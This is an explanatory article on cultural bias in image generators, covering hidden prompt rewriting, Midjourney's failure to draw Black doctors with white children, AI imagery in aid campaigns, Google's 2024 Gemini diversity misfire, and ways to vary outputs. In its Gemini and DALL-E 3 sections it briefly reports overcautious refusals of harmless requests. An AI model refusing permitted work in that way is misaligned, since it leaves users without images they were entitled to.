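These results show that the models had learned more about national styles than they used by default, but not that they had learned what banku or a jebena is. The 15 regions mostly represent large languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the score measures only whether a picture looks as if it comes from the right region. A crude stereotype could pass that test, because Shi and colleagues had experts remove stereotypes from the reference pictures but did not instruct the two AI judges to penalise them in the models' output. Even with an explicit description, more than half the pictures failed.

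The remedy also uses the language of the prompt to infer which culture the user wants. This benchmark uses French to represent parts of Africa, although people in Paris and Montreal also write in French. A Turkish speaker who asks for a silver milk jug may want one in a Turkish style or may just want a jug. Amplification replaces one default with another, which may suit more people but not everyone.

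### The prompt the user doesn't see

In many commercial systems, a language model expands or translates the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Users usually can't turn this off and often don't know it happens. The web versions don't show the revised prompt, but some developer interfaces return it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) used those interfaces to study the rewriting separately from the pictures.

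Researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", covering 14 subjects including work, religion, housing and politics. They submitted each prompt in English without naming a country, and then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. The rewritten prompts often contained national symbols that the original prompts hadn't asked for.

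| The user's request, in English | System | Some of what the rewriting added |
|---|---|---|
| An opposition politician in Australia | DALL-E 3 | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |
| A person doing sports in Egypt | DALL-E 3 | The Nile and the pyramids |
| A lawyer in Finland | GPT-Image-1.5 | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| A person dressed for a party in Morocco | Imagen 4 | A silk kaftan, gold jewellery and carved arches |

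To compare countries, Urman and colleagues calculated a markedness score. They turned each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far the version with a country was from the version without one:

markedness = 1 − similarity(rewritten prompt without a country, rewritten prompt with a country)

A score of 0 would mean that naming the country changed nothing. The United States had the lowest scores in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. So the systems treat a request that names no country most like a request about the United States.

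Urman and colleagues stress that a high score isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. Some of the distance may also come from the change of language, since the prompts without a country were in English, as were those for the United States and the United Kingdom, while most of the others were in another language.

Their flattening score is more informative about lost variety. It is based on the words, excluding place names, that the rewriting adds often for one country and rarely for others. The score averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive in this way and the share of the 280 prompts that receive at least one of the ten most distinctive words. Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest. Few of the words added for them were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts, whatever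 the subject. Alps and chalets were common across the prompts for Switzerland, as were snow and pine trees across those for Finland. Prompts for Egypt got pyramids, and those for Mexico got sombreros, mariachi bands and cactuses.

Finland and Switzerland are rich and well documented, so a shortage of data can't explain this. The rewriting model could presumably supply many details about Finnish lawyers, but it adds whatever is most recognisably Finnish. This makes it harder to request images of ordinary life in a country. Someone who wants a Finnish lawyer in an unremarkable office may have to ask for no snow, and requests that contradict a strong association are even harder to fulfil.

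To test whether the rewriting caused stereotyped pictures, the researchers gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, two image models that don't rewrite prompts. All the prompts were in English and about Australia, India, the United Kingdom or the United States. Another AI model described the pictures, and the researchers compared the descriptions. With rewritten prompts, the pictures' average flattening score rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. The pictures showed kangaroos and the outback for Australia, pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom, and marigolds and the Taj Mahal for India.

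This is a good causal test because only the wording changed. It also shows that rewriting is not the only source of stereotypes, because both image models drew bindis and dhotis for India from the original prompts. In the commercial systems, on average, only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The causal test covered four countries and one small rewriting model, GPT-5.4 nano, which the researchers had selected themselves. They extended the test to Switzerland, where they separated the effect of rewriting from that of translation and found that rewriting alone had an effect.

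Refusals can also make a meaning unavailable. DALL-E 3 refused every attempt at 72% of the politics prompts about China and 66% of those about Taiwan, compared with less than 17% for English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 did not refuse any prompts.

Hidden rewriting could help with banku, though. A language model may identify banku as a dumpling even if the image model doesn't, and it could add that word to the prompt. Changing this step would cost developers less than retraining an image model. Rewriting already changes more than scenery. DALL-E 3 rewrote "a family" as five people of five different ethnic backgrounds, which looks like deliberate diversification. If users could see and edit the rewritten prompt, they could at least remove unwanted additions such as the koala.

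### What members of a culture notice

Automatic scores can miss differences that are obvious to people who know the object. FLUX.1 drew a convincing sombrero but a poor toquilla, a straw hat from Ecuador. Raters' scores for cultural fit, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were 1.00 for the sombrero and 0.17 for the toquilla. One earlier automatic measure gave the sombrero 0.13 and the toquilla 0.11, and another gave them 0.11 and 0.09. Rege and colleagues designed a measure that separated the hats more clearly by checking the picture against the object's name as well as its kind and country. They also used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge the pictures. Its responses praised Chinese details in a picture of the Korean festival Chuseok and Egyptian details in a picture of an Iranian site.

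Raters noticed problems that resemblance to a photograph doesn't capture. A Brazilian explained that costumes in São Paulo's street carnival groups are usually cheap and contain some kind of joke, whereas the costumes in the generated image were extravagant. People gave that image 1 out of 5, but the software gave it a high similarity score. Another rater thought the generated moai, the stone figures of Easter Island, looked too perfect because the real ones have weathered.

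An early study in South Asia, *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), explains why these details matter to people. It drew on focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants suggested subjects for prompts, then discussed what four image models of the time had produced. They accepted that many different pictures of a South Asian family would be reasonable, but were stricter about subjects with a settled appearance, such as Indira Gandhi or the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore. One Pakistani participant wanted to know first whether a model recognized the reference, and then whether it would draw it in a South Asian manner or an "Orientalist" one, as an outsider might imagine it.

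The focus groups identified three kinds of failure: a model could fail to depict the subject, as with banku, show a dominant culture in place of the one requested, or depict the subject through clichés. The second kind is particularly hard to detect with automatic scores, because the dominant culture may belong to the same country. Shi and colleagues' judges would count a picture as Arab or Chinese regardless of which community within the region it showed. Rege and colleagues assign each item to a single country, so their benchmark has the same limitation.

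Qadri and colleagues didn't try to measure how often each failure occurred. They also reworded prompts that were likely to fail for non-cultural reasons. They expected "A day in Lahore" to produce pictures of daylight, so they used "People spending their day in Lahore". This was a sensible use of the participants' time, but it means the participants saw pictures only after the researchers had fixed some of the problems with the wording of the prompts.

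Evaluation by communities is still rare. *Back to the Communities* reviewed 27 studies from 2023 to early 2025 and classified only two as community-based. Most combined automatic measures with some human ratings, and the studies most often used demographic categories such as nationality or gender to stand in for culture. The project worked with 59 people from 19 countries to develop an alternative. Members of a culture score the images, explain their scores, and consider what harm a wrong picture might do. The method treats disagreement within a community as part of the result. Its drawbacks are that each culture needs its own evaluators and that an assessment can go out of date as the culture changes.

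Disagreement between raters can be informative. In Rege and colleagues' survey, one Chinese rater gave a picture of Shanghai's Yangpu Bridge 1 out of 5 because the main tower looked European, while another gave it 5 because it looked like a typical modern Chinese bridge. But some disagreement comes from mistakes. One rater called a picture of cowboy hats "pretty accurate" but gave it 1, probably after misreading the scale. With three raters per picture, one such mistake can change the average a lot.

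Study participants from a culture can also be unrepresentative of it. Qadri and colleagues required participants to speak English and recruited partly through universities, so they warn that the group may mostly represent upper-class city dwellers. Rege and colleagues ran their survey only in English, on a website for paid online work, and 92% of their raters had used generative AI at least a few times. People whose customs are poorly documented online are less likely to appear in either group.

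The generic dumpling is more worrying for the feedback loop than the bank, which anyone who wanted a picture of food would reject. A plausible dumpling could end up on a recipe site with the caption "banku", where readers who have never eaten it would have no reason to object and a later model could learn from it. None of these studies traced whether their pictures were reused in this way.

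## Global health images that reversed the request

An image generator can also fail when every word in the request is familiar. In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist at the University of Oxford, asked Midjourney for pictures of Black African doctors treating white children. He wanted to invert the "white saviour" image, a cliché of charity photography in which a white helper tends to suffering African children. Black doctors treat white children every day, but Midjourney produced only one picture of a Black person caring for a white child in the whole experiment.

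### What Midjourney drew

Alenichev worked with the sociologist Patricia Kingori and the anthropologist Koen Peeters Grietens, and they published a commentary in *The Lancet Global Health* that August. The counts below come from the NPR article *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023), published by Michigan Public.

| Request | Pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black African doctors caring for white children | More than 350 | The children were almost always Black; the doctors were white in about 22 |
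| Traditional African healers helping white children | 152 | 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints; one showed a Black healer with a white child |
| An HIV patient receiving care | 150 | 148 patients were Black and two were white |

Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children separately, but it produced only one successful picture when prompted to show them together. Adding details to the prompt, such as the food or vaccines the doctors were providing, did not help. The successful picture was a caricature, with the white child shirtless and wearing beaded necklaces.

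The HIV prompt named no race, so it tested which race Midjourney draws by default. That default depends on the scene, since Midjourney doesn't draw every patient as Black. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* tested Midjourney and three other generators on a range of diseases and found that all four showed too many white people.

In the experiment, researchers asked Midjourney for pictures of Black African doctors helping white children. White doctors appeared in only about 6% of the pictures. Far more often, Midjourney drew the doctors as Black, as requested, but made the children Black as well. The experiment still became known for complete reversals, such as one described by the Ethox Centre, an Oxford ethics institute, in which a white doctor helped Black African children.

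This more common failure may have little to do with stereotypes. The words "Black African" may have affected everyone in the picture because the model was bad at keeping two descriptions apart. The 22 white doctors are harder to explain this way. Since the children were almost always Black, Midjourney must have included both skin colours in most of those pictures but assigned them to the wrong people. If it had assigned the colours at random, about as many pictures should have shown Black doctors with white children. A better test would have included the opposite request, for white doctors treating Black children, to see whether it succeeded more often.

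Alenichev told NPR that he wasn't designing a rigorous study, and the count of white doctors is his estimate. The experiment shows that one version of one product failed persistently, but it can't give a failure rate for image generators in general.

The same three researchers later published a related test in *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (Africa Is Country, 2024). They ran the prompt "British slave trader" 100 times in Midjourney 5.2, and 96 of the pictures showed Black people as the traders. For "British slave owner", 81 out of 100 showed Black people as the owners. These results make it unlikely that Midjourney simply favoured white people for positions of power. A more likely explanation is that pictures captioned with the word "slave" mostly show enslaved Black people, and that this association outweighed the rest of the phrase.

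### Why a clear request can lose

Most image generators of this period are diffusion models. They start with random visual noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, each time moving towards a picture that fits the prompt and resembles the training data. These aims conflict when the prompt describes something rare in that data. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes how a model that can draw two things separately may still fail to combine them, because the usual appearance of the main object suppresses the unusual detail. For example, a request for a dolphin with thorns may produce an ordinary dolphin.

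Probability theory gives a simplified version of this conflict:

odds of the requested scene, given the prompt = odds of that scene in the data × how many times better the prompt fits it than the usual scene

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the data contain one picture of a Black doctor with a white child for every 1,000 of the usual charity scene, a white doctor with Black children. Even if the prompt fits the requested scene 100 times better, the odds are still 10 to 1 against it. This shows why each half of the request can succeed alone. Pictures of Black doctors, for example, are common enough that the odds against producing one are much lower. The prompt will also fit the requested scene little better than the usual one if the model detects "Black", "white", "doctor" and "children" but doesn't match each race to the right role, because both scenes contain the same elements.

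Midjourney did not answer NPR's request for an explanation, so applying this account to the experiment is an inference. *DCR* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026), which addresses prompts for rare combinations such as a snowy beach or a rainbow at night, provides some support for the general mechanism. While the model works on the full prompt, the method also calculates the direction the picture would take if the rare part were relaxed, then removes the part of the guidance that pushes it that way. This made the pictures more faithful to rare requests without retraining, which suggests that the models could already draw these combinations but tended to drift away from them.

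Another possibility is that a few famous photographs dominate the results. In *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) gave five diffusion models the titles of 767 artworks, albums, films and series, and found that some phrases do call up one well-known image. For example, "The Dark Side of the Moon" typically produces the prism and rainbow from Pink Floyd's album cover instead of a lunar landscape, even though the prompt doesn't mention the band.

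Changing one word of a title, such as "The Shriek" for "The Scream", made the models less likely to reproduce the famous image. Describing the picture without its title generally had a smaller effect, so the image does not depend entirely on the exact words. In the one model whose training data the researchers could approximate, the number of related pictures in the data had only a modest effect, and distinctive wording mattered more. The titles "The Kiss" and "Wish You Were Here" appear often in the data but almost never produced the famous images, probably because people also use those words for many other things.

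Many similar photographs are a more plausible cause of Midjourney's failures than a single famous one, because "doctor", "children" and "Africa" are ordinary words too. A study in *The Lancet Global Health* in January 2023 found roughly 1,000 photographs from the World Bank and other organisations that showed African people out of context or featured vulnerable-looking Black children.

### Do newer generators still fail?

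Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the doctor experiment on the generators of 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from *IMPLICIT-Bench*, in which Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) included the kind of opposite request that the Midjourney experiment lacked. They wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes. The first left a detail open, such as the gender of "a mover helping with relocation". The second specified the stereotype (a man), and the third specified the opposite (a woman). They generated three pictures from each prompt with Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, and had another AI model judge what the pictures showed.

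| Pictures from the open prompt that showed the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | About 38% | About 38% |
| One or two | 81% | About 53% |
| All three | 97% | 54% |

In the scenes where the default was strongest, 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite of the stereotype showed the stereotype instead. Every sampled picture of "a woman mover" showed a man. For Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, 48% of the pictures for the opposite request showed the stereotype in the scenes where its own default was strongest.

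The 97% overstates how well Qwen-Image follows instructions, because it would probably have drawn the stereotype in those scenes anyway. Requests for the opposite did not fail more often as the default grew stronger, but they failed differently. Failed pictures usually showed neither option in scenes without a default, but mostly showed the stereotype in scenes with a strong one. If somebody publishes one of these stereotyped pictures, it adds another example of the popular association to the feedback loop.

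These percentages do not apply to prompts in general, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept only those where Qwen-Image already tended to produce the stereotype. They also tested two recent commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, but only with the open prompts. On a scale of stereotyping from 0 to 5, these scored 3.49 and 3.16, close to Qwen-Image's 3.39. Their default images are about as stereotyped as Qwen-Image's, but the two generators may be better at following a request that contradicts the stereotype.

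Simpler requests can change the output. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) used prompts designed to diversify pictures of people in five occupations, including chief executives and nurses. Several generators' images changed a great deal, and some overcorrected. DALL-E 3 made every chief executive a woman, and Grok-2 showed almost no white people in several occupations. But a picture of one chief executive is a simpler request than the doctor prompt, which requires the model to keep two people's descriptions apart.

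An automatic correction also has to identify the stereotype. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite the open prompts to make the pictures less stereotypical. They scored the pictures from 0 to 100, giving credit for less stereotyping only if the picture still matched the prompt. The score was 27.4 without rewriting and 26.6 with it. When they told the rewriting model which stereotype to avoid, the score rose to 36.0, although a different AI judge found no significant improvement.

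Users can sometimes get the image they want by supplying pictures when a text prompt fails. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant older Africans on a fashion runway and at first got ragged, poor-looking people. He then gave it about 40 pictures, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows, some of which he had edited. Midjourney eventually produced the confident, well-dressed elders he wanted. This took far more work than typing a sentence, and he had to know what was missing from the first images.

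### Aid campaigns and stock libraries

Aid organisations were already publishing AI images in 2023. A World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco-control account posted a picture of a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve." Photographers told Alenichev that the picture looked artificial, and the WHO later confirmed to NPR that it had used Midjourney. The WHO said it had wanted to avoid exposing real children to tobacco products or stigmatising them with language about starvation. Amnesty International used AI images to illustrate police violence in Colombia and withdrew them after criticism. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Amnesty said it had not wanted to expose real protesters.

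*The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) lists the more practical attractions of AI images. A photographer's work for a global health campaign can cost thousands of dollars, and the permits and travel take days to arrange. An AI picture takes minutes and requires no consent from the people it appears to show.

Protecting a vulnerable child's identity is a good reason to avoid a photograph, but asking for consent gives people a chance to object to how a campaign portrays them. A photographer on location may also record things that nobody at head office would have thought to request, whereas an image generator uses defaults for whatever the prompt leaves out.

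By 2025 the practice had spread enough for Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues to warn of "poverty porn 2.0", artificial images that exploit suffering to attract pity, in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (2025). Alenichev had collected more than 100 AI images from aid campaigns, according to DESIblitz, or hundreds, according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025). The collection shows that agencies publish such pictures, but measuring how common the practice is would also require a count of their real photographs. The United Nations took down a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict after the *Guardian* asked about it.

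Stock libraries, which sell ready-made pictures, offer similar images. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports a count by the photographer Robert Kneschke in which AI images made up almost half of Adobe Stock's collection. Users had uploaded more than 300 million of them in three years, a total that photographers took 20 years to reach with real pictures. Adobe disputes these figures, which cover every subject and so are weak evidence about images of poverty in particular. PetaPixel also searched for "poverty" on Freepik, another stock site. The results it showed were all AI images, but the first results may not represent the whole collection.

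Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, said that customers' demand drives the supply and that controlling it is "like trying to dry the ocean". He is right that the demand existed before the software. But a stock site also decides how to rank its search results, so it has more influence than he suggests.

Wilkins's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* describes Freepik pictures of white volunteers surrounded by starving Africans, the cliché that Alenichev had tried to invert. The prompts are unknown, and the sellers may have requested exactly that scene. The pictures therefore show that people publish the cliché, but not that they wanted something else and settled for it.

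Some organisations have begun to discourage AI-generated images. darpe.me (2025) reported that Plan International, a children's charity that had used AI images itself, advised against generating pictures of individual children. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* recommends hiring local photographers, asking people in existing photographs for fresh consent, or using maps and diagrams instead. These measures would interrupt the loop at publication, before any developer collects the pictures.

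The reporting documents that people publish, sell and reuse these images, but not whether any later model was trained on them. Alenichev and his co-authors predicted in 2024 that AI pictures of Africa would fill more of the web, which would make developers more likely to collect them for training. Developers could still exclude labelled pictures, and Benest (2025) notes in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped* that those for sale are clearly marked as AI.

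Labels can disappear when somebody copies a picture, and captions can mislead even when the label remains. An Africa Is a Country article on how AI misrepresents race and colonial history includes a Midjourney picture of King Leopold II of Belgium as a Black man. The caption is the prompt, "King Leopold II Of Belgium Colonizes Congo", followed by the software's name and version. A reader of the article knows that the picture is wrong, but a program that collects only pictures and captions would record it as a picture of Leopold.

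## Google's 2024 attempt to diversify Gemini's images

Midjourney probably drew a Black King Leopold by accident, but Google's chatbot Gemini drew similar pictures in February 2024 because Google had deliberately tried to make its images of people more varied. Google switched off Gemini's ability to draw people three weeks after launching it.

### What users asked for and what appeared

Users posted the pictures on the social network X. As Phan recounts in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, they had asked for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers in 1943, and almost none of the people in the pictures were white. A screenshot of a request for the King of England showed a more mixed group: a middle-aged white man, an illustration of Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man.

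The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2024), could not verify which prompts had produced the best-known pictures. Annoyed users chose what to post, so we can't tell from the posts how often Gemini made these mistakes. Gemini also often did not produce images of white people when users asked for them, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024).

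Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that someone who asks for football players "may want to receive a range of people", so Google had tuned the feature to provide one. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and that images of people would return only after extensive testing.

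He didn't say which harmless requests Gemini had refused. Gemini declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square when the Associated Press tested it that day, but Google may have intended those refusals.

Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked either. Phan suspects hidden prompt rewriting, which OpenAI had used to add words such as "African" or "Asian" to requests, but notes that this isn't certain. OpenAI's later system, DALL-E 3, made such additions inconsistently. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) found that it added the word "diverse" to "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people". All 20 of the paper's pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who looked young, white and male.

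Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff new launch procedures and more testing. Images of people returned later in 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and clear product principles. Google excluded images of children and photorealistic images of identifiable people. The announcement does not explain how Gemini now decides whether a request calls for a range of people. Dai and colleagues' test of Google's recent generator, Nano Banana 2, showed that the stereotypes Google had wanted to avoid persist.

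### Vague pictures and varied sets

In 2022, Hutchinson and colleagues named their two strategies for open-ended requests "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out" and "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". For the prompt "a wedding", the first would produce a vague picture and the second a varied set of pictures.

A vague picture is meant to fit every scene the words could describe and no others. For "a wedding", which implies little more than two people, it might show two figures from behind, in outline, against a blurred background. But even an outline can be too specific, because a wide skirt suggests a Western gown. Stick figures would avoid that, but few people want them on a wedding invitation. Vagueness doesn't work at all for "wedding attire displayed on a mannequin", one of the paper's examples, because the clothes are the subject. A single picture also can't leave open whether "bat" means the animal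 or the object used to hit a ball.

In a varied set, one picture might show a bride in white in a church, another a Hindu couple walking round a fire, a third a couple at a Shinto shrine and a fourth two people in everyday clothes signing a register. A user who had pictured only a church wedding would see that there are other kinds. A system can also mix the strategies. For "a boss", Hutchinson and colleagues suggest a set that contains both varied faces and stick figures.

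Under either strategy, the output must include whatever the prompt specifies. If someone asks for eight tall buildings, the image should show eight. Gemini broke this rule when it varied the appearance of the "founding fathers", because the term refers to particular men. A varied set of images for "a German soldier in 1943" could differ in the soldier's rank, the season or the place.

For an open request such as "football players", Gemini's adjustment produced something like a varied set, but only the people varied. Raghavan's examples all concern the people in a picture, not what the scene means. For "a wedding", such an adjustment could return four couples of different ethnicities, all in white dresses and dark suits, which would still be a single interpretation of a wedding.

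### Looking up the facts first

Other image models make the same mistake when told to show diverse people. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled 756 test cases about groups of people in historical events, 600 of them about race. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an instruction to show diversity. Gemini couldn't be included because Google had switched off its images of people. They used software to sort the faces into seven racial groups, and compared the results with the historical record.

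| What DALL-E 3 received | Groups correctly shown or left out, of seven | Net number of groups beyond the record |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| The request and "from diverse racial groups" | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 4.8 | 1.0 |

In the last row, a language model first looked up who had taken part in the event and added that to the instructions. This more than made up for the loss of accuracy, so developers can diversify images without making them less historically accurate. The absolute numbers are less reliable, because software that identifies race from generated faces makes mistakes. The historical labels also came from a language model, though two people who checked a sample of 130 judged about 93% of them correct.

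A developer also needs to test for both too little variety and too much, since a test that only rewards variety would have given Gemini's images of soldiers a high score. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) offers a benchmark that penalises both. For example, it treats a Pope as male and a Maharaja as Indian.

### Which interpretations, and how many of each

A system that returns a set of wedding pictures needs a list of interpretations and a share for each, but there is nowhere to look up the correct mix. Generating more pictures doesn't supply the list. When *CulturalFrames* (2025) generated several pictures from prompts that had already led to cultural errors, the same errors tended to recur.

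One way to reduce repetition is to choose the pictures as a group. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) describes a method that starts with a large pool of candidates and picks a subset that are both high-quality and different from one another. If a model draws a certain kind of wedding 1% of the time, eight independent pictures have about an 8% chance of including it, compared with 47% for a pool of 64 and 72% for a pool of 128.

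The selection software must then count that wedding as a difference worth keeping. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) reports that the group method produced the most variety of the existing methods it compared, but the variety it mentions is in poses and backgrounds. It also finds that picking 8 images from 64 or 128 makes the method extremely slow, and it proposes a faster one.

Once a list exists, a system can produce a chosen mix precisely, at least for simple attributes. When asked for 50 pictures with 90% women and 10% men, *DebiasPI* (2025) produced 45 of women and 5 of men. The developer still has to choose the mix, and there are at least three ways to do so.

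Giving each interpretation an equal share of the images includes even those that few people hold. But the shares depend on how the list of interpretations is divided. Tamil and Punjabi weddings would split one share under a single entry for "Indian wedding", while listing them separately would double India's share.

Showing groups in proportion to their actual numbers avoids that problem, but small groups then rarely appear. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) gives an example in which doctors are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. Fifty pictures in those proportions would include about three Black doctors, compared with twelve or thirteen if the four groups had equal shares. For customs, such figures often don't exist.

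The mix of images a system produces can also depend on place. Baum and Villasenor argue that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the people typical of each city. If the prompt names no place, a system could use the user's location, which works well for choosing a banknote's currency or the side of a car the steering wheel is on. It would work less well for a Somali in Oslo who asks for a picture of breakfast and wants canjeero. It would also keep users in each country from seeing other countries' interpretations, much as Google's results for "Buddhism" kept users of each language from seeing those of other languages.

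Nizam and Davis leave the choice to the user. Their system takes a target, such as equal shares or published statistics, writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the pictures among those prompts. They measure the result by

error = Σ (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* is a group's share of the pictures, *q* is its target share, and Σ means adding the squared differences over all groups. With three skin-tone groups and equal targets, the error is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.67 if everyone falls into one group. Across 30 occupations, the average error in their main model fell from 0.129 to 0.030. In high-status jobs, people with the second-lightest of six skin types fell from 69% of the pictures to 27%.

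An older method called EntiGen did worse than no correction at all, with an error of 0.378. In its pictures of people in high-status jobs, 77.9% had dark skin, against a target of 33.3%. Nizam and Davis explain that captions often mention dark skin but rarely mention light skin, so words for dark skin change a picture much more than words for light skin do. The same imbalance could explain why Gemini's pictures contained so few white people, though Google has not said so.

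These results concern skin tone, and customs would be harder to handle. Nizam and Davis also did not check whether naming a group changed the clothes or the setting, which would matter a lot in a picture of a wedding.

### When to ask the user

A system can also ask what the user wants. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

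value = expected result after the answer − expected result of the best guess

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people who type "a wedding" want a white dress, and that a picture scores 1 if it matches what the person wants and 0 otherwise. Always showing a white dress scores 0.8 on average. If asking always leads to the right picture, it scores 1, a gain of 0.2. If 98% want the white dress, asking gains only 0.02, and slight annoyance at being asked outweighs that. A system that follows this rule therefore asks least often when the popular association is strongest, which is when people with a minority interpretation most need it to ask.

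Giving some details more weight could correct this. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had a language model estimate how uncertain and how important each missing detail is. When a user requests a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, their system asks about the cuisine before the type of wood. Participants preferred its pictures to those made without questions in more than 80% of 550 comparisons. But the system gives a detail the same importance for every user. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that in a furniture advertisement the table may matter more than the food.

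Researchers trained a small language model to ask better questions. They removed details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. In one test it recovered 78% of the missing details, compared with 28% before training. They then had 76 people try to recreate photographs over 456 rounds. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions per round and finished in 440 seconds, compared with 4.9 questions and 534 seconds with the untrained model. Their answers improved the picture's resemblance to the photograph slightly, by 0.016 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.009 for the untrained model.

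Questions in words assume that users can describe what they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann et al., 2026) instead lets people choose among pictures, or "Other" if none is right. In a study with 128 participants working on their own ideas, people rated the results 19.8% closer to what they wanted than when they wrote prompts themselves, with no extra workload. Pictures may suit minority interpretations especially well, because a person can recognise canjeero without knowing its name. But a language model proposes the options, so this works only if canjeero is among them.

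All three studies measured how well a picture matched what the user wanted, so their figures don't show how often a question introduced someone to an interpretation new to them.

### Every mix is somebody's choice

Critics can object that a developer who picks four kinds of wedding imposes a default just as the data did. *The Myth of Culturally Agnostic AI Models* (Cetinic, 2022), an early comparison of two image models, supports this. It used the same prompts with Stable Diffusion, whose base model was trained on unfiltered web data, and DALL-E 2, whose developers had removed violent, sexual and frequently repeated images from the training data. For "Starry night", Stable Diffusion returned images like Van Gogh's painting, while DALL-E 2 returned more literal images that had lost the popular association without gaining a less common cultural meaning.

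Given the prompt "Songs of faith and devotion", Stable Diffusion produced mostly Christian imagery and DALL-E 2 mostly Eastern imagery. Cetinic suspects that an attempt to reduce Western bias in DALL-E 2 had reversed it, and argues that no position on correcting bias can be neutral. The comparison uses a few selected prompts, and OpenAI did not confirm the cause, but the argument about neutrality doesn't depend on either the comparison or the suspected cause.

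Leaving the model alone isn't neutral either, because the mix then reflects who published most online and which data the developer collected. Users can't avoid a default, but a developer can tell them what it is and let them change it. Nizam and Davis's system records the target and its sources. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a tool that lets users set the mix of attributes and checks the pictures against it. Participants in *Back to the Communities* proposed a simpler approach, in which models respond to open requests with a range of cultural settings.

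This reply is a convincing defence of open, adjustable defaults, but it doesn't excuse Gemini's default, which was hidden and hard to override. User control also has limits. Nizam and Davis warn that people could set targets that exclude a group. The developer's default still matters too, because many users will never change it.

Public complaints are an uneven check on that choice. Google reversed its decision within three weeks because so many people know what the founding fathers looked like. If Gemini left a Tamil wedding out of a set of wedding images or drew it wrongly, far fewer users would notice, and Google might never hear from them.

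## Metaphors for time: how similar language models' answers are

A single answer gives a user little idea of what a model has left out, so researchers ask models the same question many times and compare the answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave 25 language models open requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They reported that the answers to that request formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

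They took their requests from records of real conversations with GPT-4, kept about 26,000 that had no single right answer, and chose 100 of these for the test. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Software then scored how similar each pair of answers was, with a maximum score of 1. It did this by comparing lists of numbers representing the answers, as Rege and colleagues did for pictures.

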